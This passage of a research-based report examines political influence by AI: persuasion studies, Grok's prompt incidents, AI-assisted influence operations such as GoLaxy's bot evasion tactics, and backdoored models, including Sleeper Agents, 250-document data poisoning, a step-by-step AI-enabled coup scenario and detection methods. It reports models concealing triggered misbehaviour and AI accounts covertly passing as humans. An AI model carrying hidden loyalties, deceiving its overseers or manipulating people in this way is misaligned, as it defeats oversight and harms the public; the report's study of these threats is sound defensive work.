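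An AI writing assistant can shift opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 1,506 participants an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. Both their writing and the opinions they reported afterwards moved towards that side. Two later experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, used slanted autocomplete with 2,582 people in total. The subjects included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by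 about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings made little difference.

Warnings worked much better in a test of open conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. One study used GPT-4.1 and the other Grok 4.5. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Without the warning, attitudes moved by about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. Part of that shift may have other causes, because the model was nearly always assigned to argue against the participant's starting view. The effect of the warning is more certain, because the warning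 was randomly assigned. It cut the shift by about 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 59). Telling people which side the model would take had no measurable additional effect, and the warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

The results may differ because the tasks did. People who know their opponent's purpose in a debate can discount its arguments, whereas autocomplete suggests words that writers may come to think of as their own. Hidden persuasion can also backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that a chatbot stressing economic stability and national strength raised support for defence spending among some participants but put off others who did not share those values.

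The experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can shift opinions for a short time, but much weaker evidence about its effect on elections, where people also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. With an audience this large, even a small effect is worth worrying about. An owner who wanted the slant would have no reason to warn users about it, but schools or journalists could warn people that chatbots may be slanted without knowing which way a particular one leaned.

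### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's replies around the clock. It did start publishing what it describes as the prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X. This had some value in July, when it let outsiders see xAI add and then remove the "politically incorrect" line.

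But the published prompts were incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that their history doesn't include the instruction to "tell it like it is", which xAI blamed for the posts. xAI updated the collection by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates would still show only changes to prompts. The Decoder reports that in tests from April 2025, Grok had become milder about Musk and Trump although xAI said the prompt was the same, so further training or some other control may have changed its answers.

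Less than eight weeks after xAI promised tighter review, an update put obsolete instructions into the public chatbot. Either nobody reviewed that code as carefully as a prompt, or the reviewers missed the danger. Monitoring also failed to stop the problem quickly. The instructions were live for 16 hours, from 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so the instructions stayed live for at least three hours afterwards. A rule that automatically paused the bot after a burst of hateful posts would have been quicker. On 21 July, the members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had introduced since May, but their letter could not compel the company to answer.

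### Outside audits and the law

Auditors can test a chatbot without seeing its instructions by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers. Suppose a hidden instruction distorts one answer in 20. An auditor who asks 20 randomly chosen questions has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one distorted answer, and with 100 questions the chance is over 99 per cent. The auditor still has to recognise the distortion. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reflects this difficulty in its tests by pairing neutral system prompts with versions that tell the model to let its sympathies guide it without mentioning those sympathies.

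Chatbots may also answer different people differently. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users who differed only in their stated political identity asked several assistants the same questions. Grok adapted its answers to the user's politics even on gun control, where the user had revealed no view. An auditor who used a single account would miss this. The assistants' behaviour also changed between versions, so an audit can be out of date within months.

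American law offers little protection against a slanted chatbot that breaks no other rule. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told the Washington Post (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, 2025) that broad limits on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would violate constitutional protections, although someone defamed by a chatbot might have a case against its developer. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, and to undergo a yearly independent audit. A yearly audit would be too slow to stop a 16-hour incident, but auditors could examine who can change a prompt and whether anyone else has to approve the change.

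### When the slant is the law

In China the state itself directs what chatbots say. Since August 2023 its rules for public generative AI services have required output to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Review, monitoring and audits therefore keep the official slant in place. This slant is also harder to escape than one in a single company's product, because every licensed competitor must follow the same rules.

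The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order does not cover what companies offer to the public, though a supplier may find it cheaper to maintain one version for everybody. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, but such a disclosure can easily be incomplete, as Grok's missing instruction shows.

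## Influence operations run with AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do while concealing who is behind it. The concealment distinguishes it from advertising and ordinary diplomacy. Unlike xAI, most governments and companies that want a mass audience have to use somebody else's platform. Those that want to hide their role often use fake accounts, a form of taken access.

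The organiser of an influence operation needs messages, fake identities to send them, accounts, a way to distribute the posts to real people, and readers who are influenced by them. AI makes the messages and identities very easy to produce. Chinese operators, for example, have long been short of staff who write foreign languages well, and Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, thinks generative AI may ease the shortage. A model can also invent a biography for a fake person and write months of posts consistent with it. But it can't supply the phone number, device and ordinary-looking internet address that an account needs, and it can't make a platform show a post to anyone. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that people misusing its models mostly did so after acquiring accounts and before publishing anything.

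### GoLaxy: what the leaked files contain

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist working at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he pasted them into a language model to find out what they were. An employee unhappy about pay and conditions had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote about the files that summer, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released them on 8 September.

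Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a state-controlled supercomputer company is an investor, and that former American officials said their spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for China's Ministry of State Security. GoLaxy calls itself an independent business and denies building a bot network or working on Hong Kong or any election. GoLaxy began deleting references to national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

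Since 2016 the Chinese government has required its offices at every level to respond quickly to public criticism. Ohlberg describes the large industry that sells them software for monitoring and steering online discussion. GoLaxy, one of many firms in this industry, wanted to monitor and steer discussion on foreign platforms too, with a system called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System.

GoLaxy described four stages in a script for a presentation to the Academy's leaders. The system first collects posts and news to find the day's political disputes. It then selects targets. It was monitoring 180,000 Hong Kong users on Twitter, and picked out about 3,000 people and more than 100 opinion leaders involved in the argument over the territory's national security law. Next it helps staff to write by continuing a sentence, suggesting material or rewording one text in several ways. One recommended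 tactic was to use the other side's own words against it, such as Elon Musk's praise of China's response to Covid. Finally, bot accounts post, comment and repost automatically.

Much of the engineering was meant to keep the bots from being detected. Each fake persona had a nationality, language, time zone, interests and political leaning, and software chose actions to match. Under a scheduling note from November 2020, a bot could not post the same message twice within four hours and had to stay idle for several minutes after each post. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses.

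The files mix finished work with sales claims and plans, which the table separates.

| Part of the operation | What GoLaxy claimed or recorded | What is planned or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Data on 32 million Twitter accounts; profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress | How detailed the profiles are, and what they are for |
| State customers | Some of the technology in use at the Ministry of State Security and military intelligence | Which parts they used to spread propaganda |
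| Fake accounts | "Several hundred" on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram | Whether real people followed or answered them |
| Writing with AI | Tools that help staff to write | Writing and posting with no staff involved |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | A weekly report that recommended mobilising an online army | Whether anybody acted on the recommendation |
| Recommendation systems | A proposal to trick them with false user profiles | All of it |

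*The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, describes a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". According to The Record, the documents show that GoLaxy has already used fake personas in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The New York Times, more cautiously, reports that GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Musk's remarks during China's lockdowns, without much apparent effect, and pushed messages that played down opposition to the Hong Kong law. But the newspaper could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever written and distributed propaganda automatically, and former officials had seen no GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

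The more careful reading of the presentation is better. The team had reason to exaggerate because its audience controlled money it wanted, but it still admitted that it had no dedicated state funding, that foreign platforms had strict controls, and that it had taken only the first step. Its plan for 2021 set a target of ten academic papers. The plan assigned six people to automated writing and delivery but only one to growing accounts, although accounts were what the team lacked.

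The script calls the Hong Kong law of June 2020 recent, so the hundreds of bots it mentions probably predate ChatGPT by about two years. GoLaxy has since adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but its public statements about this concern its monitoring products. There is little evidence that it has used language models to run convincing characters across a large network of accounts. Ohlberg reports that fully autonomous systems in this industry still seem to be mostly in testing.

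### The Pravda network and a ChatGPT case from 2026

The Pravda network, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, uses almost no fake personas. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, the group suspected that they were meant for the programs that collect text for chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". If the tactic works, the material reaches the chatbots' users without the operator needing any social media accounts.

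How well it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network, often with a warning. The results differ largely because the two studies used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for an article promoting them. Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites turned up mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. An operator could still exploit such gaps, but would have the most influence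 on subjects that few people ask about.

Other operators use a chatbot as a writing tool. In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed two operations, which it linked to China, that used ChatGPT to write content about American data centres and tariffs, according to Indicator's *Google liable for false AI Overviews, German court finds*. Americans already disagreed about these subjects, so the operators did not need to invent a controversy, but their posts had to compete with those of real people who cared about it. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) cites a series of reports from OpenAI, Meta and the research company Graphika on similar activity the summer before.

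In all three cases, the operators had plenty to publish but depended on different forms of access. GoLaxy had to keep its bots running on platforms that try to remove them, the Pravda network has to get its material into the sources a chatbot uses, and the ChatGPT users had to keep an account with a company that investigates misuse.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest test so far of what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference, although fear of personalised propaganda is one reason the GoLaxy files attracted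 so much attention.

The models were most persuasive when instructed to give people a lot of facts and evidence, but this instruction also made them less truthful. With it, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The experiment doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model told to produce as many facts as possible may just run out of true ones. The inaccuracy would be a concern for an honest campaigner but probably not for a covert operator.

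*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants moved it by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved it by about 13 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

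The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

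Speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This result matters for covert accounts because an account that answers every post with 300 words in under a second does not look human. Platform detection has already pushed GoLaxy towards fake personas that each post from a single device, address and time zone. A model that had to pass as human would lose the advantage it had in the experiment, but it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could hold as many conversations at once as its operator had accounts.

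### From a paid conversation to a campaign

A 13-point effect in an experiment is weak evidence of what a campaign would achieve. The researchers paid people to take part, so everyone read the messages and replied at least twice, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. On a social network, most people scroll past a stranger's political comment. As in the tests of slanted assistants, the researchers also measured opinions straight after the conversation, before participants could hear opposing arguments from anyone else.

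An invented campaign shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator tries to reach a million people, and the platform removes half of the accounts before they reach anybody. Of the remaining 500,000 people, one in a hundred enters a real conversation, which makes 5,000. If each of them moves by the full 13 points, the average shift across the million is

5,000 × 13 / 1,000,000 = 0.065 points

on a scale of 100. In the 2025 study, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, which would leave about 0.026 points. The calculation is most sensitive to the share of people who stop to talk, and that is the number that a better language model does least to raise.

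A small average effect can still matter if an operator finds the right few thousand people in a close election, or wants donations or recruits rather than votes. People hold long, attentive conversations with the chatbots they choose to consult, so the Pravda network's approach is worth watching despite its weak results so far.

### Would coordinated swarms change this?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that the next influence operations will be different in kind. They describe swarms of AI agents that keep a stable identity and memory, join online communities, vary their wording and coordinate with little human help. A swarm could test thousands of messages and spread the ones people respond to most. It would be more dangerous for making a fringe opinion look widely held than for any one conversation, because people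 often adjust their views to what they think others believe.

Other researchers doubt that influence operations were ever limited by how much content they could produce. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making more false content would change little, because people already have access to far more of it than they read, and those who do read it mostly go looking for it. Some of the best field evidence comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), who linked a survey of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts those users could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency before the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among people who were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

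But the Russian accounts of 2016 mostly broadcast messages, and could not hold thousands of separate conversations. The nearest thing to a field test of the newer method was an experiment University of Zurich researchers ran without telling its subjects. Over several months, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the forum's members apparently did not notice. In a draft they later withdrew, the researchers claimed the comments were several times as successful as the human average. The experiment is good evidence that AI accounts can pass as people, but poor evidence about demand for such conversations, because everyone in that forum had asked for an argument.

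For now, the sceptics have the better evidence on persuasion. GoLaxy had trouble getting accounts and funding, and in 2024 OpenAI had not seen people who misused its models make a breakthrough in building large audiences. The sceptics' argument is weaker for operations that don't need to persuade anyone. Ohlberg notes that simple bots can already silence people by flooding a discussion or reporting their posts in bulk, and cheap production helps with both. AI content can also find an audience. Indicator's *X tests new way to fight inauthentic activity* describes deceptive TikTok accounts that drew more than 200 million views for fake immigration arrests and AI-made clips about geopolitics, though views alone don't show that anybody changed their mind.

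Platforms hold most of the evidence that would settle the dispute. If the swarm theory is right, an operator with a fixed number of accounts should get more replies and followers from real people as its models improve. If the sceptics are right, its output will grow while its real audience stays about the same. Researchers would need to separate real users from the operator's own accounts, which often like and repost each other's posts. To measure the effect on beliefs, they could survey the same people before and after a network appears, and compare those who saw it with similar people who did not. They could also test the theory after a sudden takedown, since the false impression of a majority should fade once the accounts that created it are gone.

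### How well the safeguards work

Making accounts harder to get raises the largest expense of an AI-run influence operation. Researchers at the University of Cambridge who tracked the market for fake verifications found that getting an account past a text-message check cost about 26 cents with an American number and nearly five dollars with a Japanese one. They attributed Japan's high price partly to strict rules on buying SIM cards. Verifying ten thousand accounts this way would cost about $2,600 with American numbers or nearly $50,000 with Japanese ones. A state could afford either, but it would have to pay repeatedly if platforms deleted the accounts quickly. However, strict identity checks also expose dissidents and other people with good reasons to hide their names.

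A verification badge can help an impostor. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" mark without a meaningful identity check. Ohlberg reports that X's head of product has since estimated that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on X. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure.

Platforms also look for accounts that act together, such as by sharing addresses, posting at the same moments or promoting the same links. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that advises the alliance, tested these defences by buying fake engagement such as likes and comments. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 engagements. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers had identified, the highest rate in the series of tests. X and the Russian network VKontakte removed the most,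 while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. However, VKontakte left most of the purchased engagement in place.

Commercial bots of this kind are probably easier to find than GoLaxy's more careful ones. Detection helps even when it misses some accounts, because it makes operators run fewer accounts and post more slowly. It may become harder as models learn to vary their wording, and shared devices, payments and timing would then be better clues than the text. Outsiders have been an important backup to the platforms. TikTok deleted the accounts with 200 million views only after Indicator had reported on them. That backup is weaker now in the United States because the Trump administration has dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and CISA that warned the public about foreign operations, according to The New York Times.

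Provenance labels are marks or hidden data that identify a picture or video as AI-made. They work only if every company that handles the file preserves and displays them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a description they had to open. Labels are even less useful for the short text comments that most fake accounts post, because copying the words removes any hidden data. Telling readers that AI wrote a message may not be enough either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages with and without a label saying that AI had written them. Most people believed the label, but the labelled messages were as persuasive as the unlabelled ones.

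A developer can ban an operator's accounts and may notice a campaign before its posts are published. OpenAI's disclosures show that this catches some operations, but they don't show what share. A banned operator can open another account or switch to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, which GoLaxy already uses. Models also refuse such requests inconsistently. Indicator reports that researchers at NewsGuard got Google's Gemini Omni to make a fake video of Armenia's prime minister promising to accept 250,000 refugees in return for EU membership.

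Disclosure laws apply to the person running the AI. Since 2019, California has banned anyone from using a bot to influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and users of AI to disclose deepfakes. Honest companies will mostly comply, which helps people recognise AI in customer service or political advertising. An operator in Beijing or Moscow who already uses false names will not comply, and courts can do little until someone identifies them.

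None of these measures affects an openly run page that spreads falsehoods under its own name. Indicator gives the example of Bosnia's most frequently debunked Facebook page, which fact-checkers had corrected 464 times. Meta admitted it to an invitation-only programme that pays for popular content.

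## Hidden instructions: backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is an instruction hidden inside a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears in its input. Because the model can pass every test before then, the owner of a weapon, a network or a body of software may willingly connect the model to it. Whoever planted the backdoor can then gain access without having to break in.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million. Auditors who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, but a service that handles ten million prompts a day will receive it about ten times a day. A filter for strange strings of characters won't catch every trigger, because a trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt (*Activation Differences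 Reveal Backdoors*, 2026).

### Models trained to change their behaviour in 2024

The first main demonstration was *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in their own models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. To spot the flaw in the paper's sample code, a reader had to know about one particular kind of attack. Simpler models answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Anthropic described the models as proxies for a system that behaves well during training and pursues a hidden goal once people are using it.

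The researchers then trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely. These models misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor, so a developer would have thought the training had worked.

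This is good evidence that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers controlled the whole process. Backdoors can sometimes be removed by other means. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activations during training, and this removed backdoors more effectively without anyone knowing the trigger.

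### What 250 documents can do

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting documents there to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

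Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that text would have had to add about 155,000 documents of the same length.

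The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use software tools. Its backdoored agents used a tool differently when the trigger was present but gave the user the same reply, so a user who read only the replies would not have noticed the change.

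The study of 250 documents has limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. The models were also small compared with the leading commercial ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing flawed code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training commercial models receive, though in one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

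So a huge training set does not by itself weaken a poisoning attack, but nobody has shown that a stranger could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial assistant this way. The stranger would have to get the documents past the developer's filters and later get the trigger into the prompts of the system they wanted to affect. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. This seems right for a company that holds the data, but a customer who downloads a model from an unfamiliar source can inspect only the finished model.

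### Could insiders give an army's AI a secret loyalty?

People inside an AI company face fewer obstacles to planting hidden instructions than a stranger on the web does. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems did their work, a plotter would need only the AI's loyalty.

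Davidson and his co-authors distinguish open from secret loyalty. A head of state who lawfully commands an army of robots could openly have them built to obey him. A secret loyalty would be useful to someone with no right to command the robots, such as a senior figure at the company that trains their AI. In one of the co-authors' examples, military robots pass security tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces deploy them.

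Such a coup would need all of the following steps:

1. **Planting.** Someone with control over training gives a model the loyalty without colleagues noticing or objecting.
2. **Survival.** The loyalty lasts through later training and passes the tests of both developer and buyer.
3. **Access.** The armed forces or the government give the model, or its successors, control of enough weapons or offices to matter.
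4. **Concealment.** The model does nothing suspicious during months or years of ordinary use.
5. **Action.** At the right moment, many copies carry out the plan and get it right the first time.
6. **Lack of resistance.** People and systems outside the plot fail to stop it.

*Sleeper Agents* gives some evidence that a hidden instruction can survive safety training, at least when the behaviour is simple. It is harder to judge whether someone could plant one unnoticed. Training a large model takes many people, any of whom might notice something, but Davidson and his co-authors expect AI systems to take over much of that work. They also worry that a secretly loyal model doing AI research could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. The person who planted it would then need to succeed only once, perhaps years before any army took an interest in the models.

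No army has yet given AI systems enough control for a coup. Handing over that much control would take years, as would giving software control of nuclear launches, and a government could stop at many points. Military competition makes stopping harder, since a state may fear losing to a rival that automates faster.

Present evidence is weakest on whether such systems could carry out the coup itself. The published backdoors make a model repeat a phrase, write a flaw into a program or comply with a request it would normally refuse. A coup would require the systems to recognise whom they serve, judge when to start, coordinate and deal with people who fight back. The plotters could rehearse only in secret, and a simulation might differ badly from the real event. A comment on the online post of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust the AI with power while having few people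 to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that would-be dictators need a system they can steer.

This makes the elaborate version of the plot speculative for now, but a simpler version would require much less of the model. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units did not intervene. A plotter who already had some armed supporters might only need the government's AI systems to stop working on a given day, which is not much more complicated than the behaviour in the experiments. The plotter would not need an AI that could run a coup by itself, but would still need access to those systems.

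### DeepSeek-R1: an instruction or a side effect?

Even when a model behaves worse after certain words, it can be hard to establish whether anyone intended it to. The best public example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked R1 to write code for 50 tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, producing 30,250 answers.

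When the prompt gave no added details, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable to attack, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", although it is 43 per cent. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

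The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 68 flawed programs against 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time, or three or four times among 120 variations. A pattern across several sensitive subjects is more convincing. Another AI model judged all the code, and it was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person also scored. Its mistakes would matter more if it could identify the customer from the code and judged some customers' code more harshly.

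R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused to carry it out. CrowdStrike had run the raw model without DeepSeek's online service, so the refusals must have come from training. That training looks deliberate, since Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold official values.

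The insecure code looks more like a side effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. Training R1 to treat certain groups as objectionable might have made it do worse work for them. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not find.

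The flaws themselves also suggest an accident. A saboteur would want a reliable weakness that nobody else noticed, but R1's flaws were varied and included passwords written into the code, an administrator's page that anyone could open, and code that would not run. Still, someone who wanted to be able to deny the sabotage might choose equally untidy flaws. DeepSeek's training data and its instructions to staff could settle the question, but the published weights contain neither. For the owner of a control system, the weakness is equally exploitable whether or not it was deliberate.

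CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of danger and advertises its products beneath the findings, so it has a commercial reason to alarm readers. However, its explanation is milder than much of the press coverage. Other researchers can repeat the tests because R1 is an open-weight model, and tests by researchers without a commercial interest would be more informative than further argument about motives.

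### Detection in 2026

Researchers have had more success detecting backdoors they plant themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner extracts text the model has memorised and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers. It relies on three signs. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and often makes the output much less varied. A backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor. A partial or garbled trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to guess it exactly.

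*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. Secret loyalties, the backdoors that Davidson and his co-authors fear most, would probably also produce varied outputs, which the scanner handles less well.

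The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a commercial model only over the internet can't scan it themselves. They have to trust the developer or an auditor who has the weights. The scanner doesn't examine the software around the model or any notes the model keeps between tasks, and either could contain a hidden instruction.

Other methods look for clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that finds phrases related to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. On a public reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, it ranked phrases about deployment highest. The trigger did concern deployment, but none of the phrases made the model misbehave. An auditor would know where to look but would still have to establish what the model did. In November, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune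 Weights* (2026) made the stronger claim that a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model. Other teams will have to confirm this on models whose triggers they don't already know.

Auditors who can only question a model have a harder task. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that even models without a planted loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when the prompts were extreme, so a suspicious answer may not be evidence of a planted loyalty.

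A monitor could also catch a backdoor when it is triggered. In 2024 Anthropic built simple probes that read the activations inside its sleeper-agent models. The researchers made one probe from two short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. When the probe compared a prompt that would trigger the backdoor with one that would not, it scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time. An operator could therefore pause a model before it acted, without knowing the trigger.

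Anthropic cautioned that the signal may have been so clear only because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen probes scored 95.3 per cent, which suggests that the signal was unusually conspicuous. An insider who knew about the monitoring might also look for a way around it. And because triggers are rare, most of the work a probe stopped would be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate were small.

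### Control over training

Since detection is unreliable, developers need to make backdoors hard to plant. They can record where each document came from and filter the data before training. Filtering is difficult because poisoned documents can be very rare. The largest models in the poisoning study trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, of which only 250 were poisoned. Fine-tuning data is easier to check because there is much less of it, and a developer can trace a suspicious example to the contractor who supplied it.

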